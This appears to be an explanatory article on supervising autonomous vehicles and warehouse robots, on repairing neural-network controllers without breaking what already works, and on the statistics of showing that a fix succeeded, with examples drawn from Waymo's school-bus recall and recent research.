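All seven companies that Markey's office questioned claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but this car did not. This safeguard can work when the advice conflicts with something the software has recognised, for instance if an agent marks a path through a wall. It is much weaker when the software has requested help because it cannot classify the scene, since it then has little information to check the answer against.

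### How many machines one person can supervise

A safety driver supervises one car. A remote agent can serve many, because each car makes contact only when its software flags a problem. The limit depends on how often the cars need help and how long each request takes. If requests come at random and vary in length, a standard formula gives the average wait W for an agent who is busy for a share ρ of the time and needs an average time h per request:

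$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,h$$

Suppose each car in a fleet needs help once an hour and each request takes a minute. One agent could serve at most 60 cars. With 30 cars, the agent is busy half the time and a car waits one minute on average. With 54 cars, the agent is busy 90 percent of the time and the average wait is nine minutes. Companies can shorten the wait by pooling their agents. Ten agents who share 540 cars are just as busy, but the average wait falls to about 40 seconds because each request goes to whoever is free.

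Pooling doesn't help when all the cars need assistance at once. If a power cut stopped all 540 cars, the last one would wait almost an hour. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* mentions that hundreds of Waymo cars stalled in intersections during a blackout in San Francisco and blocked emergency vehicles. A company therefore needs enough agents for the worst hour, but on an ordinary day many of them will have little to do, which again makes it hard for them to stay alert.

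People outside the companies cannot do this calculation for real fleets. In February 2026 Senator Edward J. Markey, who favours federal rules for remote assistance, wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. According to his office, all seven refused to disclose how often their remote agents intervene. Waymo said that half of its agents work overseas, and Tesla said that its agents may drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. Reported average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, but Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (Axios, 2026) reports that Markey urged federal safety officials to investigate.

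Markey's office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. It might, but frequent requests don't necessarily mean the cars are dangerous. A car that stops and requests help whenever it is uncertain about a bus will probably be safer than one that guesses. To judge a fleet, regulators would also need to know how often the agents' answers were wrong.

Having many remote agents helps only if the software flags the problem in time. In Tempe, the software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, which was too little time for a remote agent to look at the scene and respond.

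### Designs that help

For emergencies that leave only a second or two to react, the best-supported remedy is automatic braking, which does not depend on anyone's attention. Volvo had fitted the Tempe car with such a system, but Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving because the two systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian moved. Its braking system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, but a closed-course test by Thatcham Research in Britain also found that the standard car either avoided a crash dummy or slowed substantially. When Uber resumed testing, it left Volvo's system on.

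Uber also went back to two people per car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two hours. If the driver looked away from the road for several seconds, a camera system now sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. This addressed the weakness the crash had exposed, which was that nobody regularly reviewed the earlier cameras' recordings of drivers.

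Bainbridge recommends automatic alarms for rare events, and automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. To preserve skills, she suggests letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. The warehouse's supervisors could make some of the picks by remote control every day. She is sceptical of making people keep a log to hold their attention, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also advises against adding artificial failures, because they would teach operators to distrust the machine.

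A preview of the planned movement, such as the headset display that Jiang and colleagues tested, gives a person more time only if they are watching it. Bainbridge raised this objection to displays that show operators the correct values for a process, arguing that people will not watch them if the automation hardly ever fails.

Remote assistance leaves more room for improvement, because a stationary car can usually wait. A company could split the Austin prompt into two questions, show the agent a short video instead of a single moment, and add a "not sure" answer that keeps the car stopped. It could also require a second agent to confirm any answer that would let a car pass a possible school bus.

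The second agent adds less the more often it repeats the first one's mistakes. Suppose each agent wrongly clears 1 in 100 stopped buses. Both would wrongly clear the same bus in 1 of 10,000 cases if their errors were independent, but in 1 of 200 if the second agent repeated half of the first one's errors, perhaps because the picture is poor. One cockpit study found that a second crew member did not reduce pilots' automation bias, which gives some reason for caution. The second agent should therefore answer without seeing the first answer, and preferably from a different camera view.

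## Can a controller be repaired without breaking what worked?

Suppose the warehouse's arms drop heavy boxes, and operators have supplied good corrections. Engineers still have to incorporate those corrections into a network that also packs light cartons, glass jars and everything else, mostly well.

### Why fixing one failure can cause others

Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2025), in *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation*, describe a hypothetical care robot that can reach its patient from every room except the kitchen. After a repair, it can reach the patient from the kitchen too, but it now drives unsafely in the patient's bedroom. Like the warehouse's network, the robot's network uses the same parameters in every situation.

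Retraining a controller to fix one failure can cause another, even when it has only two parameters. Suppose an arm sets its suction to a + b × weight in kilograms, with a = 0 and b = 5. A 2 kg carton gets 10 units, which is right, since it crumples above 11 units. A 10 kg box gets 50 units but needs 60. Engineers then train the controller on heavy boxes alone. Ordinary training adjusts each parameter in proportion to its effect on the error, so it stops at about a = 0.1 and b = 6. The box now gets 60 units, but the carton gets 12.1 and crumples.

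The values a = −2.5 and b = 6.25 suit both, giving the carton 10 units and the box 60. Training did not find them because the new data contained no light cartons. Researchers call this loss of an earlier skill catastrophic forgetting, and the obvious remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones.

Sometimes no setting suits both. If b were the controller's only parameter, the box would need it to be at least 6 and the carton would need it to be at most 5.5. More data can't fix this, so engineers have to give the controller more parameters or decide which failure to accept. They make the same kind of choice when they change the goal of training. A larger penalty for dropped boxes favours a tighter grip, even if it crushes more cartons.

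A repair can therefore raise the average success rate and still do damage, as in this invented day at the warehouse:

| Item | Picks | Failures before repair | Failures after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy boxes | 1,000 | 60 | 12 |
| Light cartons | 6,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Glass jars | 500 | 2 | 20 |
| Everything else | 2,500 | 18 | 18 |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 70 |

The success rate rises from 99.0 to 99.3 percent, but jars now fail ten times as often. There may also be regressions in the unchanged rows, since the 20 failures with light cartons after the repair may involve different cartons from the 20 before it.

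### How much robot foundation models forget

Robot foundation models are large networks, such as vision-language-action models, that developers train on broad data before adapting them to particular jobs. In *RECALL*, Karli and Fitzgerald (2026) measured forgetting in one such model, π0-FAST, on ten simulated tasks. They collected new demonstrations for the five tasks on which it did worst, starting each one at the point in a run where a monitor first predicted that the robot needed help. They then retrained the model in several ways and tested it in 50 runs per task. The table gives success rates in percent.

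| Training data and method | Five weak tasks | Other five tasks | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 32.0 | 87.6 | 59.8 |
| New data only | 0.4 | 56.4 | 28.4 |
| New data only, with much smaller steps | 34.4 | 91.2 | 62.8 |
| New data only, with elastic weight consolidation | 32.0 | 90.8 | 61.4 |
| New data plus old data for the weak tasks | 42.8 | 83.6 | 63.2 |
| New data plus old data for all ten tasks | 47.2 | 90.0 | 68.6 |
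| New data plus all the old data | 49.2 | 95.6 | 72.4 |

Training on the new data alone nearly wiped out the skills it was supposed to improve, probably because the new demonstrations started partway through a task and contained few examples of how to begin one.

Elastic weight consolidation tries to protect old skills without old data. It adds a penalty to the training error:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda \sum_j F_j\,(\theta_j - \theta_{0,j})^2$$

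Here θ₀ denotes the old parameters and F estimates how much the old behaviour depends on each one, so training can change unimportant parameters with little penalty. In these tests the method preserved the old skills but did not improve performance on the weak tasks. Smaller training steps had much the same effect.

Mixing in old data worked best, but the choice of old data mattered. When Karli and Fitzgerald replayed only the old demonstrations of the weak tasks, the overall rate rose by 3.4 points while the other five tasks fell by 4. This matches the pattern in the warehouse table, although both changes are small enough to be due to chance. All the results are slightly inflated, because the researchers saved several versions of each model and reported whichever did best in the test.

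Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, found hardly any forgetting, even without old data. They trained vision-language-action models on one simulated task after another by reinforcement learning. Instead of changing the original parameters, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a product of two thin matrices to each large one:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If W₀ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers, but training adjusts only 16,000 when B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows. On three sets of tasks, average success reached 81, 93 and 90 percent. Success on earlier tasks fell by at most 1 point on average, and on one set it rose slightly. Elastic weight consolidation again held back learning, with average success of 66, 83 and 87 percent.

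Hu and colleagues attribute the result to the combination of broad pretraining, LoRA, and learning from the robot's own current attempts. Removing any one of them increased forgetting significantly. Karli and Fitzgerald's model also had broad pretraining, but it learned from an expert's demonstrations of a narrow set of situations. A warehouse that retrains on its operators' corrections is closer to Karli and Fitzgerald's case, so it should keep its old data.

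Other recent work supports parts of this explanation. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports that LoRA preserves earlier abilities better than retraining every parameter. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) finds that pretraining helps most when engineers replay little old data. When only ten time steps were stored, about 0.2 percent of the data, all the models forgot, but the one with the broadest pretraining forgot least. However, *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) reports catastrophic forgetting under reinforcement learning too, and argues that the usual evaluations understate it. Those tests used vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures and do not control robots.

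Retraining can also destroy general knowledge that robot tests don't measure. In *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), training a vision-language model only on robot movements cut its score from 88.87 percent to 0.04 percent on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a picture. Guessing would score far higher, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. Mixing robot data with ordinary picture questions in equal parts did not prevent the decline. *Actions as Language* (2025) describes such mixing as the most common effective remedy, but adds that finding a good ratio takes many training runs and real-world tests.

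### Repair with preservation

Mixing in old data makes regressions less likely but doesn't rule them out. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, 2023) therefore makes preservation a formal requirement. The task is to find new parameters that fix as many failing starting states as possible while the controller still succeeds from every state where it already did. The old controller meets this requirement, so the problem always has a solution, though it may not be a useful one.

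Lu's method is Incremental Simulated Annealing Repair (ISAR). One test case is a simulated underwater vehicle that must stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe for 30 seconds. Each run gets a robustness score, ρ, which measures how far it stayed from failure. A run whose distance from the pipe ranges from 12 to 30 metres scores +2, and one that comes as close as 9 metres scores −1.

ISAR divides the possible starting states (positions and headings) into 2,000 small regions. For each region, a program called a verifier tries to prove mathematically that the controller succeeds from every starting state in it. ISAR protects the regions where the verifier finds a proof. It also simulates runs from sampled starting states in every region and marks a region for repair if any run fails. In some regions, the verifier finds no proof and the samples reveal no failure. ISAR does not protect these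 regions at first, so a repair may make the controller fail from starting states where it had succeeded.

It then takes the failing regions one at a time, beginning with those closest to success, and tries to raise this quantity:

$$e = \text{average of } \rho \text{ (region under repair)} + \lambda \times \text{average of } \log \rho \text{ (protected regions)}$$

The logarithm falls steeply as ρ approaches zero, so a change that brings a protected run close to failure costs a great deal. Each attempt has four steps:

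1. ISAR adds small random amounts to the network's parameters.
2. It simulates runs from the sampled states and recalculates e.
3. If e has risen, the change passes. If e has fallen by an amount d, the change passes with probability exp(−d/τ).
4. ISAR discards the change anyway if any sampled run from a protected region now fails.

The number τ, called the temperature, shrinks with every attempt. A change that lowers e by 0.5 has a 61 percent chance of being accepted when τ is 1, but less than a 1 percent chance when τ is 0.1. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape dead ends, whereas a version that accepted only improvements got stuck.

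Once a region's sampled runs all succeed, it joins the protected ones. The verifier rechecks all the regions only at the end, because each check takes about six minutes, or some 200 hours for all 2,000 regions one at a time. In principle, this final check could show that a protected region can no longer be verified, but Lu and colleagues never saw this happen.

ISAR repaired 81.4 percent of the failing regions in the underwater task but only 23.5 percent in the mountain car task, and it kept every proof in both. Mountain car is harder because the car is too weak to drive straight up the hill and must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed.

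Methods without the protection sometimes repaired as much but broke more. One reinforcement-learning method repaired 81.3 percent of the failing regions in the underwater task but lost some of the proofs. On mountain car, another repaired about as many regions as ISAR but lost 89.1 percent of the proofs. A region without a proof may still work, but engineers no longer know that it does. When Lu and colleagues removed the protection from ISAR, it broke 29 regions on mountain car and 9 in the underwater task, where it repaired no more than before. It also ran much faster, taking 27 seconds instead of 1,560 in the underwater task.

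The method is far from ready for warehouse robots. The underwater vehicle's network has about 1,200 parameters, but large robot policies have billions, too many to search well with random changes. ISAR also needs equations for how the machine moves, and nobody has such equations for a loosely tied bag of marbles.

### Repairing the controller together with its proof

Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, deal with machines whose equations are unknown. They repair two networks at once, the controller and a certificate function. A certificate function assigns a number to every state of the machine, and if those numbers meet certain conditions, they prove that the controller has some desired property. For safety, the usual certificate is a barrier function, B, with three conditions:

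- B is at least 0 in every starting state.
- B is negative in every unsafe state.
- Wherever B is at least 0, its rate of change plus B itself is at least 0.

The third condition means that B has to fall more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative and the machine never reaches an unsafe state. Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 metre from a wall and can change its speed instantly. With B equal to the distance minus 1, the robot may approach at up to 2 m/s when it is 3 metres away, but only at 0.5 m/s when it is 1.5 metres away. (To prove that a machine settles at a goal, engineers use a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the goal, positive elsewhere and always falling.)

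When both the controller and the certificate are neural networks, the conditions may fail in some states. The researchers' monitor runs the machine, records its state every 0.1 seconds and checks the conditions. If the robot is 2 metres from the wall at one check and 1.85 metres at the next, B has dropped from 1 to 0.85, a rate of −1.5 per second. Adding the earlier value of B, 1, gives −0.5, so the monitor reports a violation, although the robot has not hit anything. A second version estimates how soon a violation could occur and warns in advance.

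Each reported state becomes training data and adds the size of its violation, here 0.5, to the training error. Training reduces this error by changing the controller, the certificate or both. It could remove this violation by slowing the robot down, but not by making B large everywhere, because B must stay negative at states too close to the wall.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. The original controller kept the drone in safe states 93.99 percent of the time. Retraining only on states where something had already gone wrong raised this to 96.61 percent, and retraining on certificate violations raised it to 99.13 percent while using fewer new examples. In a second test, a ship's controller was already almost perfectly safe, so the researchers repaired only its certificate, which then had far fewer violations.

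However, the repaired networks are not proved safe. After the best repair of the drone's controller, its certificate still broke the third condition about 9 percent of the time. The method also has no step that protects earlier successes. Time spent in safe states is an average, so it can hide a regression, as in the warehouse table. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a repair could make a controller worse, though they never saw this happen. They recommend starting with a controller that is already at least 90 percent safe.

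### Searching for failures and testing old cases again

Engineers can also search for dangerous situations. Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024) did this with the video game Super Mario Bros. in *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*. A search program tries moves, backing up whenever Mario dies, until it finds one route to the end of a level. The points on that route that it had to back up to are dangerous but survivable, so each becomes a test. The program brings Mario to that point and lets the controller take over, with a 1 percent chance of a random move at each step. The controller fails if Mario dies within a set number of steps.

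A second program produces demonstrations without a human player. It starts with the successful route, then changes and recombines the moves over 5,000 runs, favouring sequences that score well and reach new places. This is a form of fuzzing, which tests software with many altered inputs.

To repair the controller, the researchers select the parts of successful demonstrations that lie near the failed tests and mix them with recordings of the controller's own play. They gradually raise the share of demonstrations from zero to half so that the training data does not change abruptly. After the controller has had more practice in the game, they rerun all the tests.

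In level 4, the first repair fixed most of the original failures but caused new ones elsewhere, and overall safety fell. A second repair removed most failures, but one test still failed in three of the experiment's five repeats. Extra training without the demonstrations could also make this controller less safe. In level 3, the first repair brought test failures close to zero, but Mario now died at a point that no test covered. Tappler and colleagues added demonstrations from that point and repaired the controller again, which improved its play and kept test failures low.

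A regression suite is a set of tests that software engineers repeat after every change. The warehouse's suite should include items that the arms pack well, such as jars and light cartons, and every failure that engineers have fixed. Engineers should compare results case by case and keep the test cases out of the training data. Each case needs several runs, with more runs needed to detect smaller changes. Running 500 cases 20 times each, at 10 seconds per run, would take one arm about 28 hours.

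### Choosing a repair

Engineers have four main ways to fix the heavy boxes:

| Repair | What it changes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from the start on all the data | The whole network | New failures anywhere, at high cost |
| Fine-tuning on old and new data | The existing network | Loss of skills missing from the old data |
| Adding a small corrective module | The output, when the module is active | Acting at the wrong moment, or not at all |
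| Adding a hand-written rule | The cases the rule covers | Overriding actions that would have worked |

Retraining from the start avoids forgetting in the narrow sense, because the new network has no earlier training to lose. But the new network may fail in different places from the old one, so engineers can't rely on old test results. Hu and colleagues' experiments offer only a rough comparison, because they started with a pretrained model. Training on all tasks together gave averages of 86, 96 and 91 percent on the three sets of tasks, slightly better than training on one task after another. But on two of the sets it did worse on tasks outside the training data, with 51 percent against 57 on one and 85 against 87 on the other.

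Fine-tuning on a mixture of old and new data is cheaper and is the option best supported by Karli and Fitzgerald's tests. The company must have kept its old data, and the method protects only what that data covers. LoRA is also a form of fine-tuning. It trains few parameters, but they affect the whole network and so can alter any pick.

Adding a separate module leaves the original network intact. Hu and colleagues gave each task its own module, which completely prevented forgetting, but learning one task did not help with the others. With separate modules, the system must also know which one to use. The add-on that Singh and colleagues trained on human corrections had a similar problem, because its gate missed many of the moments when a person had stepped in. A module fitted to one network may also be wrong for the network that replaces it.

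If a hand-written rule has a condition as simple as a weight limit, an engineer can read it and list the picks it affects. Rules that must predict trouble are riskier. Lu and colleagues tested a shield, which works much like a Simplex monitor. In the underwater task, its prediction errors caused failures in 4.9 percent of the starts that had previously succeeded. In the mountain car task, it wrongly intervened in 41.8 percent of the previously successful starts. Rules also accumulate, and ten rules form 45 pairs that might conflict.

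The weight rule is the sensible first step for the heavy boxes because it can start today and doesn't affect the jars. Meanwhile, engineers can fine-tune a copy of the network on the corrections and a broad sample of old picks. If the copy passes the regression suite, they can release it and remove the rule. If the copy breaks jars, they still have the old network, and people can keep packing the heavy boxes.

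## How much testing shows that a correction worked?

A regression suite contains only the cases engineers thought to include, so a network that passes it may still fail in ordinary work. Suppose the warehouse's arms used to fail on 1 percent of picks, and engineers want to show that the repaired network fails on fewer than 0.5 percent. They can run it on ordinary orders and count its failures, but they need to know how many picks are enough.

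### The zero-failure rule

If an arm fails on a fraction p of its picks, and one pick doesn't affect the next, the chance of n picks in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. An arm that fails on 0.5 percent of picks gets through 100 of them without a failure 61 percent of the time, so 100 clean picks are weak evidence. By convention, engineers require enough picks that an arm at the limit would have at most a 5 percent chance of a clean run:

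$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The engineers need 598 picks without a failure to claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.5 percent.

A 95 percent confidence level means that an arm whose failure rate is at or above the limit would pass the test at most 5 percent of the time. It doesn't mean that an arm that passes has a 95 percent chance of being good enough. If engineers test 14 candidate networks that all fail on exactly 0.5 percent of picks, which is the limit, there is about an even chance that at least one will pass, so they have to report the candidates that failed the test too.

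The rule can also reject arms that meet the requirement. A repaired arm with a true failure rate of 0.4 percent is within the limit, but it would complete 598 picks without a failure only about 9 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of passing, an arm must fail only about once in 2,700 picks, which is one-thirteenth of the limit. If engineers decide in advance to allow one failure, they need about 950 picks, and the 0.4 percent arm would still pass only 11 percent of the time. Giving that arm an 80 percent chance of passing takes about 29,000 picks, or three days' work for the whole warehouse.

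All these numbers assume that the picks are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) covers the case where assessors doubt this assumption for successive miles driven by a self-driving car. In the warehouse, the 598 picks might come in batches of ten identical cartons, with the arm either handling every carton in a batch well or failing on all of them. The test would then amount to about 60 independent trials, which support only the claim that the failure rate is below 5 percent.

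Engineers who just want to know whether the new version is better than the old one can compare the two directly. If the old version fails at rate p₁ and the new one at p₂, each needs about

$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

picks. The 1.96 limits the chance of seeing a difference where none exists to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. Telling 1 percent from 0.5 percent takes about 4,700 picks for each version. Even then, one in five repairs that really halve the failure rate will not show a clear improvement. If both rates were ten times lower, the engineers would need about ten times as many picks.

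### Why rare harm takes so many miles

The same arithmetic makes testing much less practical when the failures are road deaths. Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied it to self-driving cars in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*. US drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse would take 275 million miles of driving without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

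Cars will sometimes be involved in fatal crashes, so this is a lower bound. Kalra and Paddock also worked out the miles needed when failures do occur:

| What the test must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
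| Rate 20% lower than human drivers', with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

"Driving to Safety" concluded that test driving alone cannot show before release that a car is safe enough in terms of deaths and injuries. Comparisons with human drivers are also uncertain, because people fail to report many crashes and human driving keeps changing. The US had 1.73 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 1994.

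Fleets have grown since then. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) gives a federal figure of 2 million miles a week for Waymo. At that rate, its cars would drive 275 million miles in about two years and eight months. In September 2026, Waymo (2026) reported a total of 270 million autonomous miles. That is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their rule assumes no deaths and a car that doesn't change, and Waymo has changed its software many times over those miles.

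### Do miles with the old version still count?

Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability at City, University of London, defended the RAND argument in an exchange that Jones (2025) quotes in the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. He noted that the argument assumes that neither the system nor its use changes, and he considered its conclusion right for anyone whose only evidence is distance driven without an accident.

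Taken strictly, this rule resets the count to zero with every software change, so no version will ever drive far enough. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall covered software from a release on 20 August 2025 until another on 5 November. At 2 million miles a week, the fleet would have driven about 22 million miles in those 11 weeks, less than a tenth of what the rule requires.

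If a change affects only how a car behaves near school buses, most of its motorway driving should stay the same, so discarding all the old evidence seems too harsh. But engineers cannot assume this of a retrained neural network, where a repair can break something unrelated. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) argue in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* that reusing all the old evidence can lead to overconfidence, while discarding it wastes information that was expensive to collect.

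Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor start from a partial statement of belief. Ordinary Bayesian inference updates a complete set of probabilities for every possible failure rate as evidence comes in, but few assessors could justify the set they start with. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) require only a statement such as 90 percent confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. They then work out the least favourable set of probabilities that fits this statement.

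In the least favourable case, a car that misses the goal is only just worse than human drivers, because that is the hardest kind of bad car to detect by driving it. With no deaths in n miles, the confidence c that the car is at least as safe as human drivers follows from

$$\frac{c}{1-c} = \frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-p}\right)^{n}$$

where θ is the initial confidence, ε is the fatality rate the engineers were aiming for, and p is the human rate. A confidence of 90 percent means odds of 9 to 1, and 95 percent means 19 to 1, so the clean miles only have to improve the odds by a factor of about 2.1. That takes 69 million miles. An assessor who starts with 10 percent confidence needs a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles, considerably more than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

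The reduction in required miles therefore comes from the initial belief, and driving them only raises that belief from 90 to 95 percent. Zhao and colleagues suggest supporting the initial belief with evidence such as verification of a simple braking system that backs up the network. An assessor who doubts that evidence has no reason to accept 69 million miles as sufficient.

For a software update, Zhao and colleagues add a second belief, the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. It needs about 19 million new miles if the assessor is 99 percent confident, and about 170 million, more than the old version needed, if the assessor is 80 percent confident. The 170 million figure is so high partly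 because the calculation does not separately assume that the new version probably meets the original goal.

More clean miles with the old version can eventually increase the number of miles the new version has to drive. They make it look more likely that the old version was close to perfect, and in the least favourable case this is exactly when the new version is worse than the old one. This increases the small doubt about the update that the new version's miles have to remove.

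A company would find it very hard to justify the difference between 99 and 80 percent from its own experience. If 2 of its last 50 updates had made the driving worse, it might estimate about a 96 percent chance that the next one won't. Regression tests can support a higher figure, but somebody still has to judge how much higher.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give a more modest example, in which a car with unchanged software moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. If the assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no worse, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. After 200 summer scenarios, the winter evidence raises the confidence from 84 to 90 percent, and further winter evidence adds hardly anything. They leave the combination of new software and new surroundings to future work.

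### Cheaper evidence

Since engineers can't wait for hundreds of millions of miles after each fix, they also use evidence that costs less per test.

Engineers usually start by replaying the failed episode. If the repaired network still plans the same bad grasp, the repair hasn't worked. A good grasp is evidence about only one case, which probably influenced the repair. A network can pass this test because it has learned to recognise the box in that episode.

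In simulation, engineers can make the box heavier, turn it or dim the lights, and run thousands of versions of the episode overnight. According to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Showers Us With More Information On Driving Simulation* (2026), Waymo's simulator can generate data from cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, for events as rare as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. But 598 simulated picks without a failure are evidence of a failure rate below 0.5 percent only in that simulator. Engineers can check the simulator by running the old controller in it and comparing the failures with those on record, but this works only for kinds of failure that have already happened.

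Closed-course tests use real machines and real sensors. Waymo (2020) described a 113-acre site on a former air force base in California where it evaluates new software before releasing it to the fleet. Such tests are especially useful for situations that are rare on the road. If the old software drove past 1 in 50 stopped school buses, and the new software stops for a staged bus 149 times in a row, that would show with 95 percent confidence that the new software does better on that course. However, the tests will cover only the kinds of encounter the engineers thought to stage.

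In shadow mode, the new version runs on a working machine and receives its sensor data, but the old version stays in control. Engineers record what the new version would have done and examine the cases where the two disagree. If they disagree on 300 of the warehouse's 10,000 daily picks, people can review those 300 without risking any cartons. This works well for decisions such as whether to stay stopped behind a school bus. It works less well for grasping, because nobody finds out whether the new version's grip would have held. It also misses mistakes that both versions make, because engineers only examine disagreements.

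The last step before full release is to give the new version to a small part of the fleet. eWeek's *Waymo Begins Deploying Next-Gen Ojai Robotaxis in the US* reports that Waymo offered rides in its sixth-generation cars to employees in two cities before the public. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises a way to link the stages of a release to conservative Bayesian inference. At each stage, the company claims only that the cars will probably avoid failure for a limited future period, and it extends the claim as the cars accumulate safe driving. This limits the harm early on, when there is the least evidence.

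A small release reveals frequent failures quickly but can easily miss rarer ones. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars in Austin were illegally passing school buses about 1.5 times a week, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. If Waymo had given a useless fix to 5 percent of those cars, that group would have committed about one violation every 13 school weeks. Waymo would have needed 40 school weeks without a violation in that group to show with 95 percent confidence that a fix had reduced the rate at all.

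### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo has published an unusually detailed account of how it combines these kinds of evidence. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out twelve criteria Waymo uses to judge a new release. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) states that safety-relevant software updates go through the same analysis as the original system.

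Several of Waymo's criteria can help show whether a correction worked. In collision-avoidance tests, other road users create a conflict, and Waymo compares the car's response with a benchmark, such as a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver. The release must reach a minimum score in each group of scenarios. Waymo can measure compliance with traffic rules by violations per mile or successes per encounter, and successes per encounter is more useful for school buses.

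Another criterion is the estimated collision rate, compared with the rates for human drivers and earlier releases. Waymo combines actual collisions with simulations of what might have happened in near misses and other events. This provides far more data than counting crashes alone, which partly avoids Kalra and Paddock's problem. But the estimate depends on how well the simulations predict which near misses would have become crashes and how severe those crashes would have been.

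The paper, written entirely by Waymo employees, omits the company's targets and numerical benchmarks. It argues that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. That may be reasonable, but without the benchmarks outsiders can't calculate how often a bad release would pass, or tell why the software that drove past school buses passed. Waymo published the criteria, including the one on traffic rules, in the first half of 2025, before it released the first recalled version in August. The tests may have lacked the right situation, or the passing score may have allowed some violations.

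Independent research suggests that the difficulty is common. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine practitioners from nine companies, none of them based in the United States. The companies combined tests in simulation, on proving grounds and on public roads, because each exposes different faults. Simulation, for example, can miss hardware failures and delays. An important remaining gap was how to decide whether the combined evidence was comprehensive and convincing enough. The sample is small, and the researchers found seven of the nine through existing contacts, but Waymo also acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to show readiness.

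Approval is therefore partly a prediction. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the company monitors its cars after release to see whether they meet the measures it based the approval on.

### Counting failures before and after a fix

The simplest check after release is to compare the number of failures before and after the correction. This can mislead badly when the number of attempts also changes. If robot arms dropped 60 of 1,000 heavy boxes in the week before a repair and 30 of 500 in the week after, the number of failures halved, but the failure rate stayed at 6 percent, so the lower count is not evidence that the repair worked.

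Waymo's school-bus figures don't include how many stopped school buses its cars met. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes the company as saying that it had received no citations since March 2026, though most of the incidents under review came after its original fix. Cars meet few stopped school buses during the summer holidays, and a citation requires somebody to record the violation. In 2025, federal regulators thought it likely that similar incidents had gone unreported, because the fleet was driving 2 million miles a week.

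Even with constant exposure, a short quiet period may be luck. If violations average 1.5 a week, the chance of a week without any is 22 percent even with no fix at all. The chance of two such weeks in a row is 5 percent, so two clean school weeks would be reasonable evidence of some improvement. Showing that the rate had fallen by 90 percent would take 20 clean weeks.

A fix can also appear to work because of when it was made. Suppose the warehouse tracks 100 products that each cause an average of 10 failures a month, varying only by chance. In any month, about five of them will reach 16 or more failures, and those five will average about 17. If engineers repair those five, their average will probably fall back to about 10 the next month, a drop of roughly 40 percent, even if the repairs did nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It is hard to avoid because managers demand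 fixes after bad months.

Engineers can reduce the problem by using a long period before the bad month as a baseline, or by comparing the repaired products with similar ones they left alone. It is better to run both versions at once and assign work to them at random, so that both face the same products and the same season. If the warehouse gave the repaired network a random half of its picks, each version would make about 5,000 in a day, which would give engineers a good chance of telling a 1 percent failure rate from a 0.5 percent one.

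## When is a controller removed instead of corrected?

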